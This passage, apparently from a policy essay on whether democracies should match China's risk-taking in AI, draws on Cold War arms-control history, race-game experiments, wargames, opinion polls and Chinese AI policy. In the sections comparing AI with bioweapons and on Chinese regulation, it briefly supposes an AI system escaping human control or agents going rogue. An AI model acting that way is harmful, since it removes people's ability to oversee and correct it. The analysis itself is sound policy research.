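The Soviet military developed sprayers and small bombs for its aircraft, but the aircraft could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska. Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China. The Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter it. The Americans had also given up little, because they had come to doubt that germs were much use in battle.

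American allies did run a risk. Zilinskas thinks that NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack. They did not know how much they needed to prepare, because Western intelligence agencies knew little about the Soviet programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Vaccines, detectors and better spying, which the convention allowed, would have protected people in Europe from Soviet anthrax, whereas an American stock of anthrax would not have.

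Resuming the American programme might even have helped the Soviet one by giving it more to copy. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work before 1969, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design.

Most of the people the Soviet biological weapons programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 of them. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, but the programme also worked on smallpox and plague, which could have spread to other countries if they had escaped. A country can sometimes leave a reckless rival to suffer the consequences alone, but not when the harm can spread across borders.

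### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union had said it would not resume unless the Western powers did.

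France, which was not part of the arrangement, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty tests in about two months. It had announced its decision only just beforehand. One of the bombs, at 50 megatons, was the largest ever detonated. Soviet officials cited the French tests and the danger of war, but a series of that size takes months to organise, so the Soviet Union had been preparing while the talks went on.

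Khrushchev broke a promise, but he did so openly. Nobody has shown that the Soviet Union held secret tests during the pause. The United States could respond as soon as the Soviet tests began, and it exploded a device underground two weeks later. It wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962, because it had let its preparations lapse. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet series had brought real gains in weapons, and that another might become dangerous if the West made no progress. He added that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

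The moratorium therefore gave the Soviet Union a head start of several months in atmospheric testing. It didn't overturn the balance of power, since the United States had several times as many warheads. A limit on dangerous tests also doesn't have to stop research into preventing accidents. During the moratorium, Los Alamos carried out a series of experiments, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, to check that warheads would not go off by accident.

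In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from outside one another's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The American government also promised to keep its nuclear laboratories strong and to stay ready to test in the atmosphere if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. Such readiness makes a ban less risky, because a country that can resume testing in weeks loses much less if the other side cheats than one that needs eight months.

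### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood looked for a way to begin disarmament between countries that did not trust each other enough to sign anything. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed what he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. It works roughly as follows:

1. A government announces that it wants to reduce tension and names a small step it will take by a certain date.
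2. It invites the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing, but does not make its own step depend on a promise.
3. It carries out the step on time, in a way the other side can check.
4. If the other side responds, it takes a somewhat larger step. If not, it tries a few more small ones.
5. Throughout, it keeps enough military strength to deter an attack, and it answers any attempt to exploit its restraint firmly but without escalating.

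A country needs much less trust to take a small first step than a large one. In the earlier trust dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. Suppose both sides are racing and one announces complete restraint. It gets 4 if the rival follows and 0 otherwise, so restraint makes sense only if the chance that the rival follows is above one-half. If the country instead takes a tenth of that step and reverses it when the rival doesn't follow, it still gets 1.8. The smaller step is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will match it and all the later ones is above about 9%.

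The case for restraint in small steps assumes that the danger shrinks in proportion to the size of the step, and that the country can reverse it. Neither assumption holds if a slight delay could lose the race permanently. A very small step may also fail to convince the rival, or look like a trick.

In a speech at American University in June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the limited test ban followed within two months. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months a partial test of the theory that one side's restraint can lead the other to reciprocate. But negotiators had been working on a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, so the speech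 alone does not explain the treaty.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The most successful case of restraint came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons in all. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. By the end of the next day, no American bombers were on nuclear alert, for the first time in more than 30 years.

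*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) describes these initiatives. Its author, Susan Koch, worked on arms control in Bush's National Security Council. Bush challenged Moscow to take comparable steps but did not make the withdrawals conditional on a Soviet response. Only his proposals for talks and for a formal treaty required reciprocity. Koch recounts that Soviet leaders learned of the plan just hours before the announcement.

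Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October. He promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take tactical nuclear weapons off ships. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal ranged from about 12,000 weapons to more than 20,000, so the commitments covered far more Soviet weapons than American ones. Bush made further cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, replied the next day. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

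Bush's first move was much bigger than Osgood recommended but otherwise followed the same rules. Bush announced the withdrawals publicly, did not wait for a treaty and asked for a response. The circumstances helped a great deal. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved and Germany had reunited, so many of the American shells and short-range missiles no longer had a useful target. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made both governments anxious about who controlled the Soviet weapons, and collecting them in fewer places served both countries' interests. Gorbachev also needed Western help with a collapsing economy, and his government was not a confident rival that expected to win.

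The initiatives had no inspection system, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises on ground-based weapons. Still, the initiatives removed thousands of weapons. The United States had given up weapons it could do without, so it did not need the Soviet side to be perfectly honest.

The Soviet Union behaved very differently over biological weapons at that time. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and the Soviet foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the secret programme, according to Leitenberg. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied that it existed, yet a few months later he answered Bush's nuclear initiative in eight days. Admitting to the biological programme would have meant confessing to years of lies, which made it much harder for him than withdrawing artillery shells. A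 government can cooperate over one weapon and cheat over another, so its record in one area is weak evidence of what it will do in the next.

### Action and reaction in the statistics

McNamara gave the best-known statement of the idea that each superpower's weapons build-up drove the other's. In a 1967 speech excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), he said that a nuclear build-up on either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever anyone intended. If that is true, a country should expect its rival to speed up when it does and to slow down somewhat when it holds back.

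The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had already put the idea into equations, published after his death in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). Let *x* be one country's arms and *y* its rival's. The rate at which *x* grows is

*ky* − *ax* + *g*

where *k* is how strongly the country reacts to its rival, *a* is how much the burden of its existing arms discourages it from building more, and *g* stands for grievances and ambitions that have nothing to do with the rival's arms. Action and reaction is in *k*, and most domestic causes are in *g*.

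If two countries are alike and *k* is smaller than *a*, each ends up with *g*/(*a* − *k*) in arms. For example, if *g* is 10 and *a* is 1, each country has 10 units of arms when there is no reaction (*k* is 0), 20 when *k* is 0.5, and 100 when *k* is 0.9. If one country then disarmed completely, the other would fall back to 10. In this model, restraint removes the arms a rival builds in reaction, but not those it wants for its own reasons.

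Richardson found that his equations fitted military spending in Europe before the First World War very well. Later researchers have found that only some pairs of countries react to each other's military spending. Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found evidence of an arms race between India and Pakistan, but little between Greece and Turkey, in *Arms Race Models and Econometric Applications* (2003). In *Public Opinion and the Common Defense* (1992), Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett found that Soviet spending influenced changes in American military spending from 1965 to 1990, as did American public opinion to a lesser degree.

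Spending totals are a crude measure of an arms race. Two countries' budgets can rise together because both economies are growing or because both fear a third country. Budgets may also not rise together even when one country is responding to the other, because it answers missiles with submarines or responds five years late. For most of the Cold War, researchers and governments also had only rough estimates of Soviet spending.

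The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) rejected the idea of an arms-race spiral. He pointed out that after the missile gap, American analysts underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, and did so for much longer than they had overestimated. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic weapons fell steeply from its 1956–61 peak. If the Soviet Union had been reacting to American budgets, its own build-up should have slowed. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, later said, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

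This is good evidence against the simple version of the theory, in which one side's cuts promptly lead the other to cut. But the Soviet Union began the 1960s far behind. A country that is trying to catch up reacts to the size of its rival's arsenal, which can stay large for years after spending on it has fallen. Wohlstetter's figures are therefore compatible with the Soviet Union reacting to the American arsenal until the two sides were about level. However, by the 1970s the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States and was still modernising them.

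According to Zilinskas, Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War said that new Soviet weapons technology was mostly a response to American technology, and often an imitation of it. They also described generals who set their own requirements with almost no political oversight, and intelligence officers who exaggerated American strength to win money for favoured projects. So although American inventions often shaped what the Soviet Union built, how much it built depended heavily on its own military and industry. If this pattern applies to AI, an American breakthrough would speed up a rival more reliably than an American pause would slow it down.

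### How far the record applies to AI

The past cases cited in this debate are few, and people remember them because of how they turned out. Writers who warn against racing tend to cite the German bomb and the missile gap, as *Are you really in a race?* does, while opponents of restraint cite the 1930s. The Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection* quotes a passage contrasting self-fulfilling prophecies with "suicidal" ones, in which trusting a rival encourages the rival to abuse that trust, and saying that Hitler did not become trustworthy when the British trusted him. Nobody has a full list of the times a government feared a race or considered holding back, so these cases can't show how often racing or restraint works.

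Past arms races are better evidence about the danger of falling behind than about accepting a risk of accidents. The United States built more missiles than it needed because it feared a missile gap, but a country can build more missiles without making each one less safe.

By 1961 the Americans could use satellites to find Soviet missile sites and roughly count them. AI is harder to monitor and is closer to biological weapons, because civilian and military work look alike and the most important knowledge fits on a disk. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for so long because civilian biotechnology gave it a plausible cover. Large data centres are easier to see than a germ laboratory, but a photograph of one doesn't show whether the developers inside have skipped a safety test.

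A missile stays in its silo until someone launches it. The United States could wait out the Soviet advantage in biological weapons, or recover from the broken moratorium, because the Soviet Union never used the military options it had gained. An AI system that escaped human control could do harm without anyone deciding to attack. Contagious diseases are the closest parallel in these cases, and the Soviet Union kept working on them after the United States stopped.

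The largest difference between the missile and AI races may be the time available to correct a mistake. American intelligence took almost four years to lower its estimate of Soviet missiles from 500 to between 10 and 25. If a government misjudged a rival's AI as badly when the lead was only a few months, it would have to decide whether to drop its limits long before it discovered the error.

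## Experiments and surveys on responding to a rival's risks

Experimenters can put many people in the same race and watch how they respond when a rival takes risks, whereas historians can't rerun the missile race to see whether the United States would have built fewer missiles with better satellites. Pollsters can ask voters what they want their government to do. But the people in these studies aren't governments, and they have much less at stake.

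### A race game played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play companies competing for technological supremacy. They analysed the choices of 338 players, each paired with a stranger. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also earned a player between 0.6 and 2.4 points, always more for an unsafe choice than for a safe one.

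Unsafe choices exposed the winner to a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development half the time faced a 30% risk. Losers faced no risk, and one player's setback never harmed the other.

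Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people with more appetite for risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, would play differently. The results supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble didn't predict how they played. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

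The rules suggest why the size of the risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, a player could expect to earn roughly these amounts:

| Maximum risk | Both players always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A single unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize if the rival doesn't respond. Even in the 90% group, the move carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Small cuts to safety are tempting in Armstrong and colleagues' model for the same reason.

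The rules also reward matching. If a rival in the 60% group makes one unsafe move, a player who stays safe throughout loses the race and ends up with about 9 points, while a player who answers with one unsafe move ties and can expect about 56. The experiment can therefore show whether people match a rival when doing so raises their expected score, but not whether matching would be beneficial in AI.

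#### Whether players copied each other

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round. In the most detailed versions of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply (a coefficient of about 0.6), which would raise a player's rate of unsafe choices from 50% to about 65%. In the preregistered model, the coefficient is only 0.28, which would raise the rate from 50% to 57%, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

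The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, even though the paper's title emphasises it. When both players had just chosen safe development, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those further ahead played slightly less safely.

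These patterns don't prove that one player's move caused the other's. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that each choice depends on everything both players have done so far. Researchers could test for causation by pairing people with a computer and setting its moves at random.

If governments behave like these players, a country that drops a limit makes its rival more likely to drop one too. This response, predicted in the self-fulfilling prophecy argument, would add to *r*, the extra risk of catastrophe from matching. Keeping the limit would make the rival somewhat more likely to stay careful, but players in every group still made unsafe choices more than half the time, so a careful player would often have faced an unsafe choice by the other player.

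Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which people tend to imitate whoever is earning more. With a maximum risk of 10%, always playing unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with an unsafe move and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with a safe move and then copy. Always playing safe was never the best strategy. However, the simulation fits the players' real choices best when earnings have only a weak effect on whom people imitate, so it is better evidence of what the rules reward than of what the players were thinking.

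#### From players to states

The biggest difference between this game and the AI race is who bears the risk. A player's recklessness could ruin only that player, while a loss of control over advanced AI could harm both countries. It's unclear whether a shared danger would make people match each other's risk-taking more or less. Shared danger makes matching more attractive in Polborn's model, but people might become more careful if their choices could hurt someone else.

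The players were individuals making quick decisions for a few pounds, 44% of them from South Africa and 11% from Poland. Governments have advisers, domestic rivals and months to decide. They also know less about their opponents. Each player saw the opponent's last choice and accumulated risk on the screen, but the US government has no comparable view of Chinese laboratories. Copying a rival's last move could go badly wrong for a government that has to guess what the move was.

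### Attacking out of fear

In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people would strike first against a dangerous rival. They gave two people some money and a button each. Pressing the button cost the attacker a little and the other person much more, and it stopped the other person from pressing theirs. Nobody could gain money by attacking, so both did best if neither pressed. People attacked more often when the other person could attack too than when only they had a button, which suggests that fear alone led some of them to attack.

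Nir Halevy used a similar game in *Preemptive Strikes* (2017). Raising the risk of being attacked led to more first strikes, while asking people to think about what makes them trust others led to fewer. Because Halevy varied these conditions experimentally, the results are better evidence of cause and effect than the patterns in the AI race game.

These experiments support the mechanism behind the security dilemma, since people with nothing to gain still attacked someone who probably had nothing to gain either. They don't show that fear makes people match a rival's carelessness. Pressing the button protected the player by disarming the opponent, but skipping a safety test doesn't stop China from building anything. Preventive sabotage of a rival's data centres is a closer comparison, though the stakes are very different, because players could lose only a few coins and a government might start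 a nuclear war.

### Role-play with officials and experts

Role-play exercises are somewhat less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their players are better informed and the problem is more realistic. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, participants play states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In a review of 43 games played over four years, its facilitators described races as destabilising and thought that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, because players could steal each other's progress.

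This evidence consists of patterns that facilitators noticed, so it is more useful for learning how races begin than how often they do. The designers also decide which technologies exist and how dangerous they are, and the players know the game is about an AI race. If a game rewards secrecy and speed, races partly reflect those rules. The agreements may be more informative, because players tried to limit the danger even though they had reasons to compete.

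According to Girven, RAND's team held 52 exercise sessions in one year, using nine crises set around the arrival of AGI. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part. They played for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. By the time of RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND had run hundreds of sessions.

In one of the scenarios, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, players advising the American president directly faced the choice of whether to match a rival's risk-taking. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

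Players often wanted to help American companies with investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data, including classified data. These measures would mostly help America match China's capability rather than its tolerance for accidents. Players found it harder to agree on what to do beyond that. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

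The two groups had heard the same news about China, but they reached different answers because they disagreed about loss of control and the value of being first (*C* and *V* in the earlier inequality). Predd and colleagues report what divided the players but not how many took each side, and six sessions would be too few to estimate how often real officials would choose to accelerate.

The exercise can't test the self-fulfilling prophecy either. The scenario begins with China's decision to race, so the players never find out whether China would have held back if the United States had. Intelligence Rising comes closer because other people play the Chinese side and can respond, but their responses still depend on how they imagine Chinese policy.

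### Support for weapons that a rival is building

Public opinion can affect how governments respond to a rival, according to *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries. Broad public acceptance of the technology gives leaders freedom to develop it, and campaign groups can use public opposition to restrict it. Polls can help show how much freedom a government has, but they don't show what it will do.

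Michael Horowitz ran one of the first experiments on whether a rival's weapons change what Americans will accept. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), he noted that earlier polls had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons but had asked about them without context. He varied the scenario respondents read. They were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops.

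A more recent Gallup survey, reported in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, found a similar shift. 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed the weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%.

Many Americans therefore want to match a rival's weapons, but Gallup didn't ask whether they would also match its risk-taking. A better test would be to tell every respondent that a rival already has the weapon and skipped its safety trials, then ask whether the United States should skip them too.

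Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried to find out whether talk of an arms race changes people's minds, in a survey of 2,000 Americans published by GovAI (2019), a research centre. Everyone read that analysts believed the United States and China were entering an AI arms race. Some people also read one of three short articles. One urged the United States to stay ahead, another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third also warned of war but appealed to common humanity. All of them then rated two statements:

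- The United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this makes the arms race worse.
- It should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this means giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both. The articles made little difference to their answers, except that the plain warning about war reduced support for military investment. The article urging America to stay ahead had no clear effect, but this doesn't mean that arms-race rhetoric is harmless, because even the people who read no article had been told that a race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe described the survey as more suggestive than conclusive.

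### Safety rules and the Chinese lead

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a nationally representative Gallup survey of Americans. When asked to choose, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development, and 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to compete strongly in AI and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

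In the same survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But the only drawback included in the question about rules was slower development, not the possibility that China might take the lead. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so someone who mainly wants to protect personal data would have chosen the same answer as someone who fears losing control of AI.

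Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has similar figures from September, shortly after the warnings about rogue AI agents. In that poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 30% wanted companies in the United States to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

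Polls that mention the risk of falling behind are a better guide to what people think about matching a rival's risks. In June 2024, TIME reported a poll in which the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters to choose between a careful approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who wanted above all to beat China could reasonably have chosen it.

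In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead in AI as a result (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it on those terms, though they were less keen than Democrats or independents. In a Politico poll that September, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, according to Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Trump voters were especially likely to put the American lead first.

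An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, but half still preferred limits.

| Poll | Cost of caution in the question | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
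| Quinnipiac University Poll | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Vigers and Lall | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| TIME | Not being the first country | 75% in each party | – |
| Swartz | China may take the lead | A majority | A minority |
| America's New Majority Project | Asked after a warning about China | 50% | 33% |
| Goddard | Potentially falling behind | Split | Split |

Support for caution seems to weaken as the question makes its downsides clearer. The polls used different samples and wordings in different years, so comparing them can't measure how much of the drop is due to mentioning China. The poll that asked twice is stronger evidence, but people who have just read a warning may guess which answer the pollster wants.

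The options in a question can matter as much as the mention of a rival. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether to ban a local data centre (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. A poll that offers only strict rules or a fast race may therefore miss people who want to keep up with China in some other way.

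In AIPI (2025), an earlier poll by the same institute, 45% of respondents preferred to keep a lead over China by slowing it down with export controls and security requirements, while 25% preferred to speed America up with subsidies and less regulation. The other 30% weren't sure. Many Americans therefore seem to want something closer to Amodei's plan than to either matching or unconditional restraint.

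*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Because the poll asked about each goal separately, it can't show which one people would give up if the two conflicted, particularly people who gave both the highest rating.

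#### Who Americans think is ahead

Much of the public also pictures the race differently from how most policy papers describe it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June which country was more advanced in developing AI. Thirty-six per cent said China, 12% the United States and 18% neither, and a third weren't sure. Yet in May, Anthropic had said the best American models were at least several months ahead. People who used chatbots were slightly more likely than others to name the United States, but 36% of them still said China.

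Like the missile gap, a supposed Chinese lead could help a politician who wants to drop limits. But belief in that lead hasn't made most Americans demand speed. Only 43% of Pew's respondents thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The share was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. Another 34% of all respondents called it somewhat important, bringing the total to 77%, close to the 79% in Gallup's survey. An advocate can therefore describe much the same opinion as a minority or a large majority.

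### Opinion in China

Most of these surveys cover only Americans, but the prophecy argument also depends on how people in China respond. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared how strongly people in seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India.

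The study also included an experiment in which people judged regulatory schemes that differed in several ways at once, such as whether they put safety or innovation first. This design makes it harder for respondents to simply give the socially acceptable answer. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. These averages combine all seven countries, so the Chinese respondents may have had different preferences.

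The findings are evidence against the idea that the Chinese public wants AI without rules, but much weaker evidence about what Beijing would do. The Chinese government already regulates AI, so respondents could agree that AI needs regulation without criticising the government. Chinese citizens also can't vote out leaders who ignore them, and respondents weren't asked whether China should keep a limit that the United States had dropped.

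### When people say one thing and play another

Only 9% of Americans in Gallup's survey preferred speed to safety rules, while players in the race game chose unsafe development more than half the time. The two studies sampled different populations, and the survey respondents had no money at stake, which may explain some of the difference. A person could also support safety rules and still choose unsafe development in the game without contradiction, because a rule binds every AI company in the country, whereas a player who chose safety couldn't make the opponent do the same.

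That explanation works for competition between American companies. It fits competition with China less well, because an American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories and so leaves the United States in the position of the player. When pollsters mention a Chinese lead, support for caution is lower, though it often remains a majority or close to one. Voters may care less about winning than the players did, or they may not feel pressure to race until their country is falling behind.

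Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by dividing players into two teams and letting each team vote, before the race starts, on a safety rule that would bind only its own members. If most teams adopted the rule and kept it after seeing the other team move ahead, the polls would be a better guide to behaviour than the race game suggests. If most adopted it but repealed it once they fell behind, public support for safety rules might not last long after a rival took the lead.

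## How China behaves and what it reacts to

Pollsters and game designers told their American participants what China was doing, then asked how the United States should respond, but real governments have to find out for themselves what China is doing. The argument for matching holds only if China is taking risks that democracies refuse to take, and the argument from the self-fulfilling prophecy holds only if Chinese conduct depends on American conduct.

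"China" can mean the state, the companies that build its frontier models, or the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and these have different aims. A company's carelessness is weak evidence of what the government wants or of how the PLA would treat an unreliable weapon.

### Who says that China is racing

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, makes one of the fullest cases that China isn't racing to superintelligence. It compares American talk of a race with Chinese policy and debate. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win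 and that American companies are mostly racing each other.

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces who has used the story and what they wanted. One co-author's summary of the research for Transformer draws on advertisements, company papers, congressional hearings and interviews. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked the government for billions of dollars to help his company compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

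Anthropic and Nvidia have drawn opposite conclusions from the same story. Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Companies such as those selling software to the Pentagon benefit from the claim that China is racing on AI. That is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make it false. He and Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war" in 2025, put more weight on officials and policy commentators who see AI as central to national security than on industry. Whether China is racing depends on what Chinese organisations do, regardless of who in America makes the claim.

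### What the state plans and regulates

The AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for China's national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, mainly to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop general AI but doesn't commit to any. The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, which a large state-led attempt at AGI would require. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in September 2025 that most of the influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent.

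Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose AI", and the newsletter High Capacity finds that local governments use it almost interchangeably with plain "AI". A 2023 policy from the city of Beijing uses the term while offering the usual support for computing, data and applications. An American reader could easily mistake such a document for a plan to build superintelligence.

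China's public plans don't rule out a secret project, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. But a secret AGI project would need enormous numbers of chips, and China is short of them. Some of this evidence is also old, which is a more serious weakness. AI has advanced a great deal since September 2025, and advisers who doubted then that AGI was close may have changed their minds.

China also regulates its AI companies. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to assess the services' security and register their algorithms. But these rules mainly cover content, including political content, and a model that never criticises the Communist Party could still be easy to turn into a hacking tool.

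Officials have been slower to write rules for the most dangerous capabilities. The government has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, and more than three years later officials were still announcing plans for legislation, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). In September 2026 the government published its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document rather than a law, which explicitly adds loss of control to its list of risks.

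Thorbecke notes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, but thinks they have a selfish reason to take loss of control seriously, because autonomous machines could threaten the party's grip on power. The argument is plausible for AI agents loose on Chinese networks, but less reassuring for a project that party leaders think they control. Soviet leaders also cared about control, and anthrax still escaped from their plant in Sverdlovsk.

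### What the companies do

Chinese executives talk about AGI much more than Chinese officials do. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. But Chinese companies have much less money to spend on it than American ones. Kyle Chan, a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

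Releasing strong models openly is the clearest risk that leading Chinese companies take more often than leading American ones. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, its developer can't withdraw it and users can strip out its safeguards. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese government supports open release, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect the practice to continue because China gains influence and goodwill when developers abroad build on its models.

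Open release, however, is a poor fit for the argument that democracies should match China's risk-taking. It wins users but also gives the model to every competitor, so it isn't an obvious way to pull ahead at the frontier. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the success of Chinese open models still changed the release decisions of American companies, including OpenAI. This is one of the few documented cases of American developers taking on a risk partly because Chinese developers had done so. They did it to compete for users, not because safety tests were delaying a faster model.

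#### Tests and ratings

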